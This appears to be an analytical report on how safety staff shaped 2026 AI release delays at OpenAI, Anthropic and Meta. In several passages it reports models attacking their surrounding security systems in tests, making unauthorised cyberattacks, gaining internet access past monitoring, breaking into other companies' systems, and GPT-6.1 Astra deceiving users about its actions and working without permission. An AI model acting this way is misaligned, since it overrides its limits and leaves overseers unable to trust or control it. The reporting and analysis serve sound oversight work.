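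Ryan Beiermeister, the vice-president of product policy, was among the internal critics of OpenAI's adult mode. OpenAI dismissed her in early January for alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. TechRadar reported that OpenAI says her departure had nothing to do with any objections she had raised. Outsiders can't tell from these statements why she was dismissed. The adult mode's later failure doesn't settle the question either, since she could have been right about the product whatever the reason for her dismissal.

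OpenAI first planned to release the feature in December 2025, then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying that it wanted to focus on other products first and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed. Later that month it told the Financial Times that the project was "on hold" indefinitely, according to Business Today (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) still gave no launch date.

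The advisers probably did not stop the project by themselves. If their vote had been decisive, OpenAI would have had reason to stop in January, not two months later. By March it had several other reasons. Investors were worried about the feature, and Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026) mentions reported difficulties in training the models. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) notes that OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, in the same week. The advisers and employees may have prolonged the internal debate until those other reasons emerged. Investors also had influence that the advisers lacked, because OpenAI needed their money.

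### Astra's restrictions

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It expanded safety testing and paused internal work on the model where that work did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that no leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber risks before.

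Both the concern and the evidence that OpenAI could lift most of the restrictions came from the company's own preliminary tests. In one experiment, OpenAI gave models very difficult tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for the older model. OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level but safe enough to release with stronger safeguards.

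The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, got a less reassuring result. In its simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The two sets of tests used different situations, so neither result disproves the other. But a company that runs its own tests and decides when they are good enough can easily miss a situation that an outsider would have tried.

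OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first, and that OpenAI kept its most powerful cyber abilities for a small group of testers. OpenAI therefore lost some sales and some time against Anthropic, which was then insisting that it did not need to pause. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause.

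In July, members of Congress had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" that would require companies to be able to shut down their models. The White House was working on a framework for new models. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, adds that the European Union had just gained powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

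Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have made a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee should have decided. *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's announcement, does not mention the group, so readers can't tell from it whether the group's members asked for a longer delay, a shorter one or the one that happened.

### Pausing and restarting training

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused certain training runs for two weeks. It separately held back a large run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good responses, until 28 August.

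The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model gained limited internet access. Monitoring software alerted OpenAI within 15 minutes, according to Mint, and staff stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. They seem to have missed OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert or pausing the activity, unless they restrained the model in some other way first.

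OpenAI then suspended training and some other uses of its most capable models for 11 days. It used AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted research environments and fixed the weaknesses they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training restarted on 1 October.

OpenAI appears to have decided alone to resume training after the pause. It had promised to resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but how strict that condition was depended on who had to be confident. In a pilot review earlier in the year, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier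 AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public learned of the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its alignment tests

On 28 September, during the 11-day pause, OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This is the clearest case of safety staff having specific evidence against a product.

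Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers, while Mint attributes them to OpenAI's safety team. The new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users accurately what it had done. It also worked without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this was unsafe. Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

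She also said that the new model was less "lazy", OpenAI's word for giving up when a task gets hard, but that the same persistence could lead it past the limits a user had set. A product manager could reasonably have called this change an improvement. "Alignment", the degree to which a model does what people intend, has no natural pass mark, so someone had to decide how much extra deception was too much.

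By then, OpenAI had adopted rules that made this kind of objection easier. In May 2025 it had listed deception among the problems that could block a launch, and for GPT-6 Astra it had introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it. Safety staff in September 2026 could compare two models on the same tests and point to a commitment to take the result seriously, while a tester in April 2025 could say only that a model felt wrong. It isn't clear from the announcements whether anyone cited that commitment.

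The delay came at an awkward time, one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI had expected to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Holding it back was much less damaging than it would have been if OpenAI had no other models to offer. The company had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

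Releasing the model would also have been embarrassing. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission, and its president, Greg Brockman, was due at a White House event on AI the next day. Even if executives did not care about the test results, they might have hesitated to launch a more deceptive model that week.

News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or only delayed it. According to Inc. Russia, the company described a delay on 18 November, saying developers needed more time to bring the model up to its safety standards. The difference affects what safety staff achieved, because a delay gives them a chance to get the fault repaired but also lets the company argue later that a slightly better score is good enough.

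### Delays at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's position changed in 2026. On 14 August it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August it disclosed in a post that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay, which moved the start of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for Anthropic's next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing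 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, though other reports mention only the training delay.

The model did not exist yet, so no evaluator could have had a bad test result. Amodei instead argued that Anthropic should raise its standards before training anything more powerful. Safety staff have an advantage in seeking a delay at this stage, because nobody has promised the model to customers, but they have to argue from general fears and the behaviour of earlier models.

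Six weeks was a significant delay. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and he called the delays in launching models "costly". Anthropic had begun trading on the stock market on 19 November, after raising $81 billion from investors, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Its shareholders had an obvious interest in faster releases.

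Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that people at both Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether their companies' newest models could ever be safe to release. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some believed that researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. They also debated whether to keep the strongest models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

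Amodei announced the delay six days after that report. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted it, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. That statement does not rule out that employees had asked for a delay. Preparations to move more than 100 people had probably begun before the report appeared.

Even less is known about Meta's delay. In September, Zuckerberg said that Meta had held back a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model had broken into another company's systems during testing. Zuckerberg did not say who had objected. He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry didn't need to slow down together, so he had a reason to show that Meta could restrain itself.

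### What stopped the models?

The table compares these decisions. "Unnamed" means that the company announced or explained a decision without identifying the person who made it.

| Decision | Who raised the concern | Evidence | Who decided | Cost of waiting | Pressure from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024: launched | Safety staff | Too little time for tests | OpenAI's leaders set the date | A launch timed just before Google's event | Little visible |
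| GPT-4o update, April 2025: launched, then withdrawn | Expert testers | It "felt" slightly off | Unnamed | An update that users liked | Little visible |
| Adult mode, March 2026: shelved | Advisers, staff and a policy executive | Age-check errors, fear of dependence | Unnamed | Growth and revenue | Investors |
| Astra, August 2026: restricted, then released | OpenAI's evaluators | Tests could not rule out Critical abilities | Unnamed | Several weeks | Recent attack, Congress, White House, EU |
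| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026: held back | Safety staff | More deception than in the previous model | Unnamed | An October launch, with other models available | Recent incidents, White House event |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026: training delayed | Unknown | General judgement about safeguards | Announced by Amodei | At least six weeks | Lawmakers for caution, shareholders for speed |
| Muse, 2026: delayed | Unknown | Unspecified concerns | Unknown | Unknown | Recent incident |

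The doubters had a bad test result in the two Astra cases, but not in the two cases where OpenAI launched despite doubts. Better evidence may explain the different outcomes, but so may outside pressure, which increased over the same period. These cases can't separate the two explanations because none combines a clear test result with a period of little attention from politicians, investors and newspapers.

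In the summer of 2025, OpenAI delayed an open-weight model, one that anybody could download and run, shortly before its planned launch. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman as saying that the company needed more safety tests and that once the model was out, it could not be "pulled back". Altman was willing to wait even though no major incident seems to have forced the delay. He did not say who had asked for it, so outsiders can learn little from it about a safety team's influence.

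A halted release is better evidence of a strong safety team when a company with a weak team would probably have gone ahead. Most halts in 2026 happened under public scrutiny, when executives fear a scandal whether their safety team is strong or weak. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to have either kind of team. Under scrutiny, the company would hold back a faulty model with a probability of 90% if the team is strong and 70% if it is weak. A halt then raises the chance that the team is strong from 50% to only about 56%. With little scrutiny, the probabilities might be 60% and 10%, and a halt would raise the chance to about 86%.

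Even so, fear of a scandal and the influence of a safety team can both help explain a decision. OpenAI's executives could worry about launching a more deceptive model only because somebody had measured its deception. The safety staff's tests were probably necessary for that decision, even if they would not have been enough at a time when executives were less afraid of a scandal. Similarly, the civil rights office at DHS got its way with help from advocates and another federal department.

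### Quiet wins and quiet defeats

These disputes are also an unrepresentative sample, because most disagreements about a release never become public. If an evaluator persuades an engineer to remove a dangerous feature months before release, there is no dispute left to announce. Evaluators who are overruled may stay silent because they signed a confidentiality agreement or want to keep their jobs.

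Suppose safety staff at each of two companies raise 50 objections in a year. They win 40 of them at the careful company and 10 at the careless one. Each company announces four of the resulting delays, and one employee at each tells a journalist about a defeat. Newspapers will report four wins and one defeat at both companies, although the careless company overruled its staff four times as often.

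Companies also choose when to disclose delays. Anthropic announced its six-week delay in an essay in which Amodei called for new laws, and Zuckerberg mentioned Meta's delay while arguing that the industry didn't need a slowdown. Companies disclose bad news less readily. Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems during a test in May 2026, and Google disclosed this in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Outsiders don't know whether Google's safety staff held back a release because of the break-ins, or tried to and failed.

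Anonymous interviews reveal some of what companies leave out, but they are hard to evaluate. Mills had more than two dozen sources, which suggests that worry was widespread at the two companies. However, IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* points out that the article did not name the employees who feared executives would put profits first, or include a response from executives. Readers can't tell how many sources work on safety, or whether any had formally objected to a release.

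OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update is unusually frank about overruling testers, and the company published it because the launch had visibly gone wrong. Testers must sometimes feel that a model is slightly off when it is fine, but OpenAI has little reason to write about those launches. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often a tester's unease is justified.
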